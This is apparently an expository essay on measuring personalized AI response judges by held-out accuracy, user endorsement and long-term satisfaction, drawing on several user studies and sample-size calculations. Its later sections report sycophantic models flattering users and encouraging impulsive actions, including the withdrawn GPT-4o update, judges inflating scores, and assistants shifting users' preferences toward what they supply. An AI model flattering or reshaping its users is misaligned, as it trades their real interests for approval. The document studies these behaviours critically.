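- For predictions, participants rated the accuracy of one prediction from each judge, on pairs selected so that the judges disagreed where possible.

The table gives the advantage of the first judge over the second. Accuracy appears twice, once for the live version, whose profiles and predictions participants saw, and once for the version the researchers retuned after the experiment. Results marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

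| Group | People | Accuracy after retuning (points) | Accuracy at live settings (points) | Profile preference | Prediction rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, choices only | 153 | +8.1 | +7.3 | not tested | +1.46 |
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | 146 | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, change strength | 151 | +2.3 | +1.1 (n.s.) | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, choices only | 152 | +6.8 | +4.6 | not tested | +2.17 |
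| Films, affirm or remove | 151 | −0.7 (n.s.) | +0.1 (n.s.) | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, change strength | 146 | +2.6 | +0.5 (n.s.) | +1.37 | +0.52 |

In the choice-only groups, the more accurate judge also received better ratings for its predictions. This was an easy test because random combinations are a weak baseline.

The effects of feedback were less consistent. Affirming or removing inferences about dilemmas raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points after retuning. On films, the same procedure changed accuracy by −0.7 points, and the reported effect size implies a 95% interval of roughly −2.1 to +0.7, so a gain as large as the one on dilemmas is unlikely. Yet participants clearly preferred the film profile that used their feedback and rated its predictions higher. Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that predictive accuracy and subjective preference diverged on films. Changing the strength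 of inferences, by contrast, raised accuracy after retuning in both domains.

### Did the two measures really come apart?

The preferred profile contained the participants' own edits, so it had the advantage of repeating what they had said. The film sessions took a median of about ten minutes, so participants had little time to forget their edits. The choice-only groups did not do the profile comparison, so nobody compared two unedited profiles.

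Vague wording is a less likely explanation, because both profiles covered the same ten dimensions, listed as the five highest and five lowest, and differed in how they ranked them. A flattering dimension, such as moral integrity, could still have ranked higher in one profile than in the other.

Affirming a sentence also adds little information, because an affirmed inference enters the calculation at the strength the model had already derived from that choice. If a participant affirmed every sentence, the judge would still have only the 20 choices, weighted differently. A participant who changes "like" to "skip" gives the judge new information. This might explain why changing the strength helped on films when affirming did not, though the same pattern did not appear on dilemmas.

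The retuning matters more, because it means the accuracy and endorsement figures describe different judges. One setting controls how strongly the feedback shifts the judge's weights away from those that best fit the choices. The live version used a fixed value, picked to produce cautious profiles rather than to maximize accuracy. For the main results, the researchers retuned the settings on data from four-fifths of the participants and measured accuracy on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had tested everyone. This is a fair way to estimate what feedback can contribute, but no participant saw a profile from the retuned version.

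At the live settings, feedback detectably improved accuracy in only one of the four groups that gave it, but participants in all four preferred the resulting profiles and predictions. The retuning therefore did not create the gap between approval and accuracy on films. If anything, it made the gap look less widespread than it was, because at the live settings, changing the strength of inferences about dilemmas also won approval without a detectable gain in accuracy. However, the estimated gains were all slightly positive, so some may be real but too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

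The prediction ratings are also noisy, because each participant rated only one prediction per judge. The two predictions concerned different pairs, and one pair may have been easier to predict. Averaging over about 150 people reduces this noise for the group, but the data cannot show whether the individuals who gained most in accuracy also gave higher ratings.

Both results could also be right because of how the pairs were selected. Suppose the two judges disagree on one pair in 20, and the judge with feedback is right on 60% of those disagreements. By the formula used for Daniel's choices, its accuracy is higher by 0.05 × (2 × 0.6 − 1), or one percentage point. The experiment probably wouldn't detect a gain that small, but a rating task that concentrates on disagreements could.

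Simulations by Wojtowicz and colleagues give another reason not to dismiss the film participants' edits as mistaken. The researchers simulated people with known preferences who made noisy choices and gave feedback that was correct about 90% of the time. With the settings used in the live study, this feedback raised accuracy by only 1.2 points on films, compared with 3.7 to 5.7 on dilemmas. These figures are rough because each group had only 50 simulated people, but they suggest that accurate self-knowledge would have produced little measurable gain on films after 20 choices.

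The number of choices matters because feedback helps most when there are few of them. In both domains, the judge with feedback was well ahead when it had only a few choices to learn from, and the judge without feedback caught up as choices accumulated. Measuring accuracy only after 20 choices misses that early advantage, which may be what matters for a new user of an assistant.

I think people can prefer an edited profile even when the edits don't detectably improve prediction, and that this happened in more than one group. The experiments do not show that the edits were wrong. They also don't show how large either effect would be for AI responses, because the researchers tested the dimensions on AI responses only offline, without participants. Fifteen dimensions captured about 6% of the variation between AI responses, whereas ten captured about 15% of the variation between films. Editing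 a profile built on those fifteen dimensions would therefore not address most of the differences between two responses.

### A statement people still endorsed two years later

The film participants judged their profiles within minutes, but Kirk and colleagues waited almost two years before bringing back 530 participants from PRISM in September 2025. These participants had written down in late 2023 how an AI should behave. Since then, the share of them who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%.

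When shown their old statements, 488 of the 530 people (92.0%) agreed or strongly agreed that the statement still represented their preferences. The researchers then invited everyone to edit their statement until it did, and 248 people (46.8%) made changes. At least 206 of those 248 had endorsed their statement before editing it, since only 42 people had not endorsed theirs.

Many of the changes were minor. The average edit was 121 characters, and some participants only corrected spelling or grammar. Others relaxed a rule, added an exception or set new limits on what the AI should do. A researcher who asked only whether participants approved would have recorded 92% and missed these edits. If Marta were invited to edit "Short answers, no flattery", she might add "unless I'm asking how to fix something", which would help a judge more than her approval alone.

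Kirk and colleagues also asked participants how acceptable they found different sources of information for personalization, combining questions about usefulness, control and comfort into a score from 0 to 100. Written preferences averaged about 76, ratings of responses about 73, full chat history about 64, psychological characteristics 50, and physical reactions recorded by a camera 36. So participants accepted learning from judgments they had given deliberately almost as readily as learning from written statements. Marta might object less to a judge inferred from her 40 comparisons than to one inferred from everything she has ever typed.

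### Using the statement to predict a favourite

The main experiment tested systems that write responses. Each participant talked to four versions of Llama, an open model from Meta, without knowing which was which. The first was the generic model. The researchers had trained the second on preferences pooled from all PRISM participants, and the third on the same data with an added component for each individual. The fourth received the participant's demographics in its instructions, either alone or with the condensed profile described earlier.

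Participants discussed up to four topics. For each one, they sent the same opening prompt to all four systems and picked the best response. They then continued each conversation as they liked, for at least two minutes in total, before ranking and rating the systems.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as a judge. They gave it a participant's demographics, self-description and 2023 statement, along with the participant's four conversations on a topic, and asked it to predict how the participant would rank the systems. Over 1,855 trials, it picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

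The full rankings allow a rough comparison with the two-response tests discussed earlier. Four systems form six pairs, and the average rank correlation of 0.22 means GPT-4o ordered about 61% of those pairs as the participant did. This is well within the range of judges' accuracies on PRISM itself.

Kirk and colleagues compare the 40.1% with the 68.8% agreement between participants' own rankings and ratings, which they treat as a ceiling. Participants gave their rankings and ratings in the same sitting, so the 68.8% does not measure retest agreement.

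The figure could be higher than a true repeat rate, because participants moved the rating sliders immediately after ranking and may have made their ratings match their rankings. It could also be lower, because a participant who finds two systems equally good must still rank one first, and a small slip of a slider can then reverse that order.

A statement such as "be honest and don't pretend to be human" may be entirely true of its author but give no reason to prefer one version of Llama to another. The difference between 92.0% and 40.1% therefore doesn't show that people endorse statements that don't describe them.

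GPT-4o also made errors that had nothing to do with the statement. The researchers shuffled the order of the conversations, so each position should have ranked highest about 25% of the time. GPT-4o ranked the first conversation highest in 33.8% of trials and the last conversation highest in 15.0%. The participants' own favourites were spread much more evenly, with between 23% and 29% in each position.

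The study also did not test the judge without the personal information, so we don't know how much the statement helped. A rule that always named the most popular system would have been right about 31% of the time. The judge's nine-point advantage over that rule may come from the statement or from the conversations, which included the participant's own replies. A reply such as "that's not what I asked" gives a judge a strong hint. When GPT-4o instead played the participant, held its own conversations with the four systems and ranked those, it matched the participant's real favourite in 32.3% of trials, hardly better than the rule.

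### Right about the group, wrong about the person

GPT-4o did much better at predicting how popular each system was overall. Kirk and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each system's strength, once from all the participants' rankings and once from GPT-4o's rankings based on their conversations. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99, but a high correlation is weaker evidence of agreement with only four systems, and GPT-4o reversed the top two.

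A judge can match the four systems' overall popularity and still usually be wrong about which one a given participant prefers. According to the statistical model, the systems had a 31%, 30%, 22% and 17% chance of coming first with a participant. A judge that ignored the participant and picked a favourite at random in those proportions would reproduce the overall popularity, but its chance of naming a given participant's favourite would be only about 26% (0.31² + 0.30² + 0.22² + 0.17²).

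A judge that is nearly useless for Marta could therefore still help a developer learn which assistant most people prefer. But it could also mislead the developer about whether personalization helps, because GPT-4o reversed the order of the system trained on pooled preferences and the one with individual training.

Participants' own answers slightly favored the individually trained system. They rated it 5.8 points above the generic model on a 100-point scale, and the pooled system 4.3 points above the generic model. Individual training therefore added about 1.5 points, or a quarter of the total improvement. Participants also picked its first response slightly more often, in 31.8% of trials against 28.5%. After full conversations, it had a 51% chance of beating the pooled system in a direct comparison, with a 95% interval of 49% to 53%.

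This agrees with the small gains from personalization that Eldagla and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found for judges on PRISM data, although a response writer differs from a judge and might fail to produce what an accurate judge would recognize as better. The individual data were also two years old, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training may have already covered the returning participants' usual topics and style.

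The system with personal information in its instructions did worst. Participants rated it 3.6 points below the generic model, and the versions with and without a condensed profile differed little. Its shorter responses seem to account for much of the low rating. Its first responses averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the two trained systems, and its disadvantage in the rankings was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for length. Small open models may also make poor use of such instructions. In any case, people who endorsed their statements did not necessarily like responses written with a profile based on those statements.

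### Ratings, bids and attention

Participants also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each system, from $0 to $10. The bids were hypothetical, though the researchers explained a procedure under which honest bidding would be the best strategy. The system with the highest bid also had the highest rating in 72.3% of cases.

Both are explicit judgments that participants gave in the same sitting. Kirk and colleagues also recorded which system participants wrote to first after the opening responses, and how much they wrote to each. The favourite implied by this behaviour matched the favourite from the explicit judgments in only about 30–39% of cases, compared with roughly 25% expected by chance.

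Most of the time, an inferred judge trained on attention would therefore learn a different favourite from one trained on ratings. User behaviour provides more than one kind of evidence, and a deliberate choice between two responses is much more like a rating than like a count of messages.

We can't tell from the low agreement which signal is better. A participant may write more to a system because she enjoys it, or because it keeps misunderstanding her. The researchers had also asked everyone to talk to each system enough to form an opinion, which would even out the number of messages and weaken any link with preference. In ordinary use, Marta could abandon a bad assistant after one reply, so how much she writes to each assistant might be more informative.

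### When outsiders judge the personalization

In both of these projects, the system's intended users gave the approval. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested both response writers and judges, but used three hired annotators instead of the intended users.

The researchers took real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, and had a model extract lasting facts and preferences about each user. The annotators checked whether the conversations supported these items. A separate model sorted the reasons for their doubts, and in 54% of the doubtful cases the extraction had overgeneralized, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. Endorsement by outsiders can catch this kind of error because they see the evidence, but it can't catch a false item that the conversations support.

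The annotators then decided which items should affect the answer to a new prompt. They selected about 20%, whereas five language models selected 40–60%. A judge can have a profile that the user fully endorses and still apply it to prompts where it isn't relevant. In one example, a small model gave a user's creativity as a reason to change the answer to a factual question about musical scales.

Finally, the five models each wrote responses with and without the items that most annotators had called relevant. The annotators compared the two versions on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 was neutral and higher numbers favoured the personalized response. In 54.6% of cases, they rated the personalized response no better than the generic one. The average was 3.18, slightly above neutral, so the result is closer to little benefit than to harm.

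*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) found a more favourable result for another response-writing system, with participants preferring the personalized response in 62% of comparisons. Part of the gap may come from how ratings were counted. Zhang and colleagues group neutral ratings with unfavourable ones, so their 54.6% doesn't mean that the generic response won more than half the time.

Zhang and colleagues' design may also have understated the benefit. The prompts came from a separate dataset, so the WildChat users had never asked these questions. The annotators had to imagine what a stranger would want, and correlations between them averaged only 0.33. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that users should ideally judge personalized responses themselves.

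The same five models also served as judges of these responses, and all of them were more enthusiastic than the annotators.

| Rater | Average rating | Rank correlation with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, the open model Llama-3.3-70B narrowly agreed with people the most, although they write that the commercial models, Claude and GPT, agreed with people more than the open models did. Llama also inflated its ratings the most, but a judge that adds almost a full point to every rating can still put responses in a reasonable order, and best-of-N sampling uses only the order. The inflation would matter if a developer used the average rating to decide whether to personalize.

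These correlations are low, but so was agreement among the human annotators. If a fourth annotator agreed with the other three as well as they agreed with one another, the fourth's ratings would correlate with the group average at about 0.44. The best models are not far below this, but matching a hired stranger is a low standard for a judge meant to represent one particular user.

One cause of the inflation was that several open models gave higher ratings to responses that explicitly mentioned the user's attributes, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators showed almost no preference, with a gap of 0.03 points, while Claude rated such responses 0.39 points lower. Models that inserted more of these mentions when writing also tended to reward them more when judging, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the five models. A developer who uses one model to write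 and judge responses could therefore see high scores for personalization that makes little difference to users.

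## Satisfaction over weeks and months

Neither held-out accuracy nor endorsement measures what happens after the user has read a response or a verdict. Marta could pick the 40-word answer about the wine stain on her jumper, approve the verdict that favoured it, and find a week later that the stain is still there because the short answer didn't cover dried stains. A researcher would learn this only by asking her later. By then, the judge is only one of many things that have affected her opinion of the assistant.

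### What to record, and when

The simplest measure of later satisfaction is a *delayed re-rating*. The researcher shows Marta a response from three weeks ago and asks her to rate it again, now that she has acted on it. A fall from 80 to 50 suggests that the response looked better than it was. But she could also lower her rating of a good response because nothing would have saved the jumper.

Regret is harder to measure, because Marta can't easily regret the judge's pick when she never saw the drafts it rejected. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial of personalized assistants, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied whether users regret disclosing information to an AI, which users can answer because they know what they disclosed. To measure regret about the judge's picks, the researcher can show Marta some of the other drafts next to the responses she received, without labels,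 and count how often she would now choose the rejected draft instead.

In periodic surveys, users give an overall opinion, such as a rating from 0 to 100 of their satisfaction with the assistant over the past month. At the end of the study, the researcher can also let Marta choose between keeping her judge and switching to the pooled baseline. This choice is about the judge itself, but if she has never tried the baseline, she can only guess which she would prefer.

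Researchers can measure continued use without asking users anything, by counting how many people still use the assistant after 60 days or how often they open it. These counts are difficult to interpret. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used a companion agent for 14 days, and their average rating of its helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. The number of sessions per day showed no reliable trend, and their opening messages became about 3.4% shorter each day. A developer could see improvement, stability or decline in the same two weeks, depending on the measure.

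Less use can be a good sign. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), 19 people solved problems over three sessions with two agents, one with a memory of their preferences and one without. By the third session, coding problems took a median of 6 turns with the memory agent and 10 with the other, and satisfaction with the memory agent had risen. If a better judge gives Marta the missing step in its first answer, she will send fewer messages.

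### From the judge's pick to the user's month

With best-of-N sampling, Marta acts on the draft that the judge picked and answers a survey some weeks later. Her answer depends on the quality of the drafts as well as on the judge's choice. She will be dissatisfied if every draft is poor, even if the judge picks the best one, and a random pick would satisfy her just as well when the drafts are all good and hardly differ.

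Two judges can affect a user differently only when they pick different drafts, so a large improvement in the judge can easily produce a small one in her survey ratings. Suppose the judges pick the same draft for 80% of her requests, and on the other 20% the better judge's pick is worth 5 points more to her on a 100-point scale. If her monthly rating is the average of her satisfaction with each response, the better judge raises it by 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. The real effect could be larger, because one disastrous answer may affect her rating more than an average suggests.

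Training an assistant on the judge's scores could make the difference bigger, because the assistant learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. Two judges with the same accuracy but different errors could then produce quite different assistants. Training also involves chance, so a developer who trains only one assistant per judge can't tell whether differences between the assistants come from the judges or from chance. Training several assistants per judge would help, but it would cost several times as much.

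### A trial in which only the judge differs

A researcher can isolate the judge's effect by randomly assigning users to assistants that differ only in the judge. One group gets the stated judge, one the inferred judge and one the pooled baseline. Everyone should write an instruction and make the same number of comparisons before the assignment, since writing down what they want from an assistant may change how they feel about it. The researcher also has to decide in advance whether the judges can change during the trial. If the inferred judge keeps learning from new choices, users of the stated judge should be able to edit their instructions.

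The required number of users depends on σ, the standard deviation of satisfaction between users, and δ, the smallest difference worth detecting. With n users in each group, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 0.05 threshold, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 16σ²/δ² per group.

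Another design gives every user both judges, one after the other. If a user's two ratings correlate at ρ, this design needs about 16σ²(1 − ρ)/δ² people in total. The table assumes a standard deviation (σ) of 25 on a 100-point scale and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5.

| Difference to detect (points) | Users per group, separate groups | Total users, two separate groups | Total users, everyone tries both judges |
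|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 178 | 356 | 89 |
| 3 | 1,111 | 2,222 | 556 |
| 1.5 | 4,444 | 8,889 | 2,222 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |

The 1.5-point row is the realistic one for personalization, because individual training improved on pooled training by roughly that much in PRISM-X. Akbulut and colleagues designed their trial to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, or 7.5 points on this scale. A trial of that size can easily miss the effect of replacing one reasonable judge with another.

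Averaging several surveys per person reduces the noise. If each person answers four monthly surveys and the answers correlate at 0.5 with one another, the study needs about 700 users instead of 1,111.

### The people who leave

Some users will stop before the trial ends, and they are often the least satisfied. Suppose 30% of the inferred judge's users leave and the rest give an average rating of 75, while 10% of the stated judge's users leave and the rest give an average of 72. Among users who stayed, the inferred judge is ahead by three points. But if everyone who left would have given a 40, the average across all users is 64.5 for the inferred judge and 68.8 for the stated judge.

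The usual safeguard against bias from drop-out is an *intention-to-treat* analysis, which keeps every user in their assigned group, whether or not they finished. This requires estimating what the leavers thought, ideally by surveying them after they leave. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which 15.7% of the participants assigned to an AI did not complete all 12 sessions. The researchers found no significant difference in drop-out between conditions and used a statistical method to account for missing answers. The method assumes that whether an answer is missing depends only on things the researchers had recorded. That assumption fails if someone leaves after one infuriating conversation and never rates it.

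Akbulut and colleagues instead excluded anyone who missed a daily session. Their 992 participants each had five conversations, so the results describe only people who finished. This exclusion may not matter much over five days, but it would over a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. With 63% missing, almost any difference between the people who remain could be due to who left.

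Payment also weakens retention as a measure, because paid participants may finish a study with an assistant they would otherwise have abandoned. To find out who wants to keep a judge, researchers have to track who still uses it after the payments stop.

### Letting each user try both judges

Giving everyone both judges cuts the total in the table by three quarters. This works because Marta's first rating shows whether she is generous or harsh, so the researcher can compare her rating of one judge with her rating of the other. Half of the users should start with each judge, so that a general change over time doesn't favour the judge that comes second.

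*MemUse* (2026) followed forty people who kept a diary with an AI companion for four months. The researchers randomly assigned each session one of seven ways of giving the model access to earlier conversations. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7 after each of the 1,872 sessions. The researchers compared each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings.

They also removed nine people whose ratings hardly varied, and two more for the quality of their writing. The first exclusion makes sense statistically, since near-constant ratings contain little besides noise. But some of those nine may have been equally happy with every kind of memory. If so, excluding them makes memory seem to matter more to the typical user than it does.

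The study also doesn't test long-term satisfaction, although its data cover four months. Every participant rotated through the set-ups, so the ratings can show which one people liked right after a session, but not how they would feel after four months with only one.

The other drawback of giving users both judges is carry-over, where the first judge affects users' satisfaction with the second. After two months with an assistant that praises her, Marta may find a plain one cold, or she may be relieved. Suppose judge A is better than judge B by δ points, and half of that benefit lingers when a user switches from A to B, perhaps because A taught the user to ask clearer questions. Users who start with A then report a difference of only δ/2, while users who start with B report the full δ. With equal numbers in each group, the average is 0.75δ. A 3-point effect therefore looks like 2.25 points,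 and detecting it takes about 1.8 times as many people.

A break between the two periods gives such effects time to fade, but people don't unlearn everything in two weeks. An inferred judge used in the second period has a further problem, because its training data may include choices Marta made under the first judge. Separate groups are usually better for measuring satisfaction over months, even though they require more users. The two-period design is better suited to ratings of individual responses.

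### Liking an assistant and benefiting from it

Several experiments on sycophancy suggest that responses people like at once do not always serve them well later, which would justify the expense of tracking satisfaction over weeks and months. However, most of these experiments lasted for a single conversation.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. A later version of the study, published in *Science* in March 2026, had more than 2,400 participants, according to Stanford University (2026).

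In the most realistic experiment in the first version, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the supportive chatbot were about one point more convinced that they were right and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

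A developer using either rating would have chosen the supportive version, but it is less certain that this version was worse for the participants. The other version treated them as being in the wrong, so part of the difference between the two may come from that criticism. The researchers also chose conflicts with no clear culprit, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. They measured intentions minutes after the chat, not whether anyone apologized or felt better for it a month later.

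*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment in which Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default behaviour. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and wrote longer and more developed replies. The default model had similar effects to the validating one, so ordinary assistants may already lean toward agreement. The experiment again covered only a single conversation, and people who feel they have learned more may not make better decisions.

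A judge that picks frank responses could lose users without changing their minds. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study of 482 adults who made a choice in an invented dilemma with no right answer. Participants became more confident when an AI agreed with their reasoning. When it disagreed, their confidence did not fall significantly, but they were less interested in using AI for such conversations again.

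### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

Early ratings and later judgment conflicted in a similar way for ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on people's preferences amplified sycophancy that participants rewarded in short-term ratings.

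OpenAI had tested the update with a small number of users, and the results seemed good, based on their clicks, their choices between paired responses and their patterns of use. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The case is good evidence against relying on brief tests, including brief tests of use, since the testers' impressions gave a better warning. It doesn't show that a longer test would have caught the problem, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days, before anyone could measure long-term satisfaction with it.

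### What changed over three weeks

OpenAI's promise assumes that users tire of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues come closest to testing this. They had 1,364 people either use no AI or discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o four times a week for three weeks. The neutral version presented several perspectives without taking sides, which makes it a fairer comparison than the critical chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

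Throughout the three weeks, participants found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after using it. They also felt more understood by it, and this feeling grew over time. The chatbot's memory was reset after every conversation, so this feeling did not come from the chatbot learning about them. Scores on a survey item such as "this assistant understands me" could therefore rise for months without any personalization, and researchers running a trial without a control group would wrongly credit the judge for the rise.

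Participants who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had preregistered this outcome as exploratory, so the finding needs replicating. But if they had measured only satisfaction with the assistant, the sycophantic version would have ranked first throughout.

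Three weeks may also be too short. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people for four weeks because earlier researchers treated that as the minimum for non-linear patterns to emerge.

Continued use was a better indicator of benefit in a study of loneliness. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that researchers assigned 296 first-year students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Students felt less negative after chatting with the AI than after journaling, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. After the study, the students who had texted each other were the most likely to carry on, so the most helpful activity could be identified from continued use but not from the improvement in mood after chatting with the AI. Students were also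 more likely to continue using the chatbot than to continue journaling, although neither had reduced loneliness.

### Personalization over several days

These trials varied how agreeable the AI was but not what it knew about the user. Akbulut and colleagues varied what the AI knew. Their participants talked to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI received a summary of an intake survey, another summaries of the participant's earlier conversations, and a third no personal information.

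Participants' perceptions of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness depended more on repeated exposure than on personalization. Since opinions shift just from using an assistant for a few days, a before-and-after comparison would be misleading here too. The type of personalization did affect how much participants disclosed and how receptive they were to advice.

The survey and memory versions only loosely resemble a stated and an inferred source. The survey covered personality, hobbies and life events rather than what participants wanted from an AI's responses, and the conversation summaries could include things participants had said outright. The personal information also went to the model that wrote the responses, not to a judge. Akbulut and colleagues report that an earlier randomized trial found access to chat history had no effect on how appealing people found an AI or on their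 social and emotional health, though it made them see the AI more as a friend than a tool.

### Which judge the measure favours

The inferred judge tends to do better than the stated judge when the measure is how often people use the assistant. If a tidy layout makes Marta click on a response, it may also bring her back to the assistant, and a judge trained on her clicks will favour tidy layouts. Flattery made people want to return in the experiments above, but a stated judge that follows the instruction "no flattery" will mark it down.

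Surveys tend to favour the stated judge. When Marta is asked each month whether the assistant suits her, she may think of herself as someone who likes brisk answers and check whether its answers were brisk. Her re-ratings of particular responses should depend less on her self-image, because she has the text in front of her and knows how things turned out.

Social media companies face the same choice when they rank a feed by engagement or by what users say they want to see. The two conflicted in the Facebook audit discussed earlier. Ranking by engagement would do better if success were measured by time on the site, and ranking by stated preference would do better on a questionnaire. Researchers studying an assistant can also often pick the winner by choosing the outcome after seeing the data, so they should choose the main outcome beforehand.

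### Satisfying the user by changing the user

A judge can also improve its score without learning anything, if the user's preferences move toward what it supplies. Suppose Marta wants 50-word answers and her judge always picks 200-word ones. Each week, her preferred length moves a tenth of the way toward what she receives. After t weeks, the gap between what she wants and what she gets is

gap = 150 × 0.9ᵗ words.

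After 12 weeks, the gap is about 42 words, and she prefers answers of around 158 words. Her satisfaction has risen every week, and her clicks have become easier to predict. If the judge shows her the profile "likes detailed answers", she will endorse it more readily than she would have in the first week.

This need not be bad for her. She may have learned from experience that detail saves her time, or she may only have become used to skimming. Akbulut and colleagues cite researchers who argue that recommender systems can shape users' preferences and values instead of adapting to them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from friends and family and their inclination to seek it from the AI was 0.37 points smaller, out of 7, with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. This result is only indirect evidence about judges, because it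 concerns where people look for advice, not which responses they prefer.

A randomized trial can detect such changes. Every user compares the same kinds of response pairs before the trial and at its end, and no judge selects the pairs. If the groups started out alike and end up with different tastes, their assistants probably caused the difference. The researcher can then score each judge against both the old and the new preferences. If the stated judge wins by Marta's January preferences and the inferred judge wins by her June preferences, the trial has no neutral winner, because the result depends on which set of preferences is used as the standard.

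Asking Marta in June whether her January or June self should count helps only a little, because the assistant has already influenced her by then. She could say in January which changes she would welcome, such as learning to ask better questions, and which she would not, such as coming to need praise. But she would be judging changes she hasn't experienced yet.

Of the three approaches, only long-term follow-up can take consequences into account. A careful reader can choose advice, endorse the reasons for it and still be worse off for following it, and more comparisons made on the same day would not reveal that. Satisfaction doesn't fully capture consequences either. Someone who never apologizes to a friend may remain happy with the assistant that advised against it. The researcher should therefore also ask about results, such as whether the stain came out, whether the lease caused trouble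 and whether the two friends are still speaking.

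## Comparing a stated and an inferred judge on all three measures

Each measure tends to favour either stated or inferred preferences, so a researcher who uses only one measure can't tell how much of the result comes from that tendency. Scoring both judges on all three measures shows whether the result depends on the measure, as it does if the inferred judge wins on held-out accuracy and the stated judge wins on endorsement.

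### Two judges that differ only in their source

The two judges should be tested on the same users and built on the same base model. Otherwise, one may win only because its model is better. If one judge is trained on other people's choices, the other should be too. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), people compared app screens generated by AI models. The inferred judge could draw on 12,000 earlier judgments by 20 other people, but the judge that used a new user's written preferences had no such data.

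Each user should also spend the same amount of time on both sources. Marta wrote "Short answers, no flattery" in a few seconds, but her 40 comparisons took much longer, so comparing her two judges would partly measure the difference in her effort. Peng and colleagues' 20 participants each spent 2.5 to 4 hours on 600 comparisons, or 15 to 24 seconds per comparison. At that pace, a user could make 25 to 40 comparisons in ten minutes, though long text responses take more time to read. So Marta should also get ten minutes to write and revise her instruction.

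A study that tests only one amount of time can still mislead, because the better source for a new user may not be the better one after a month. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments, feedback in words helped most when the judge had few choices to learn from. Repeating the study with two minutes and with thirty would show whether the ranking changes.

Half of the users should write their instruction first and half should do the comparisons first, since either task can influence the other. Everyone then makes a fresh set of private choices for the accuracy test. A few days later, they say whether they approve of each judge's verdicts. Finally, the researcher randomly assigns each user an assistant steered by one of the two judges, and six weeks later asks how satisfied they are. All users have seen verdicts from both judges before this assignment, so that exposure can't explain a difference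 between the groups.

### An invented result

If about 2,070 users are split into two groups, the difference in satisfaction has a standard error of 1.1 points, assuming the same standard deviation of 25 points as before.

| Measure | Inferred judge | Stated judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 71% | 67% | Inferred ahead by 4 points |
| Endorsement of verdicts | 74% | 83% | Stated ahead by 9 points |
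| Satisfaction after six weeks (0–100) | 66.1 | 66.8 | Stated ahead by 0.7 points, standard error 1.1 |

The inferred judge predicts these users' picks better, but the users approve the stated judge's verdicts more readily. With this many users, both gaps are too large to be due to chance. Reporting only one of these measures would make one judge look clearly better.

The satisfaction result is inconclusive. Its 95% interval runs from 1.5 points in the inferred judge's favour to 2.9 points in the stated judge's favour. The trial can reliably detect only differences of about 3 points, twice what individual training added in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, so the result doesn't show that the judges are equally good. It does make a large difference unlikely, which is enough for a developer who would switch judges only for a 5-point improvement to keep the current one.

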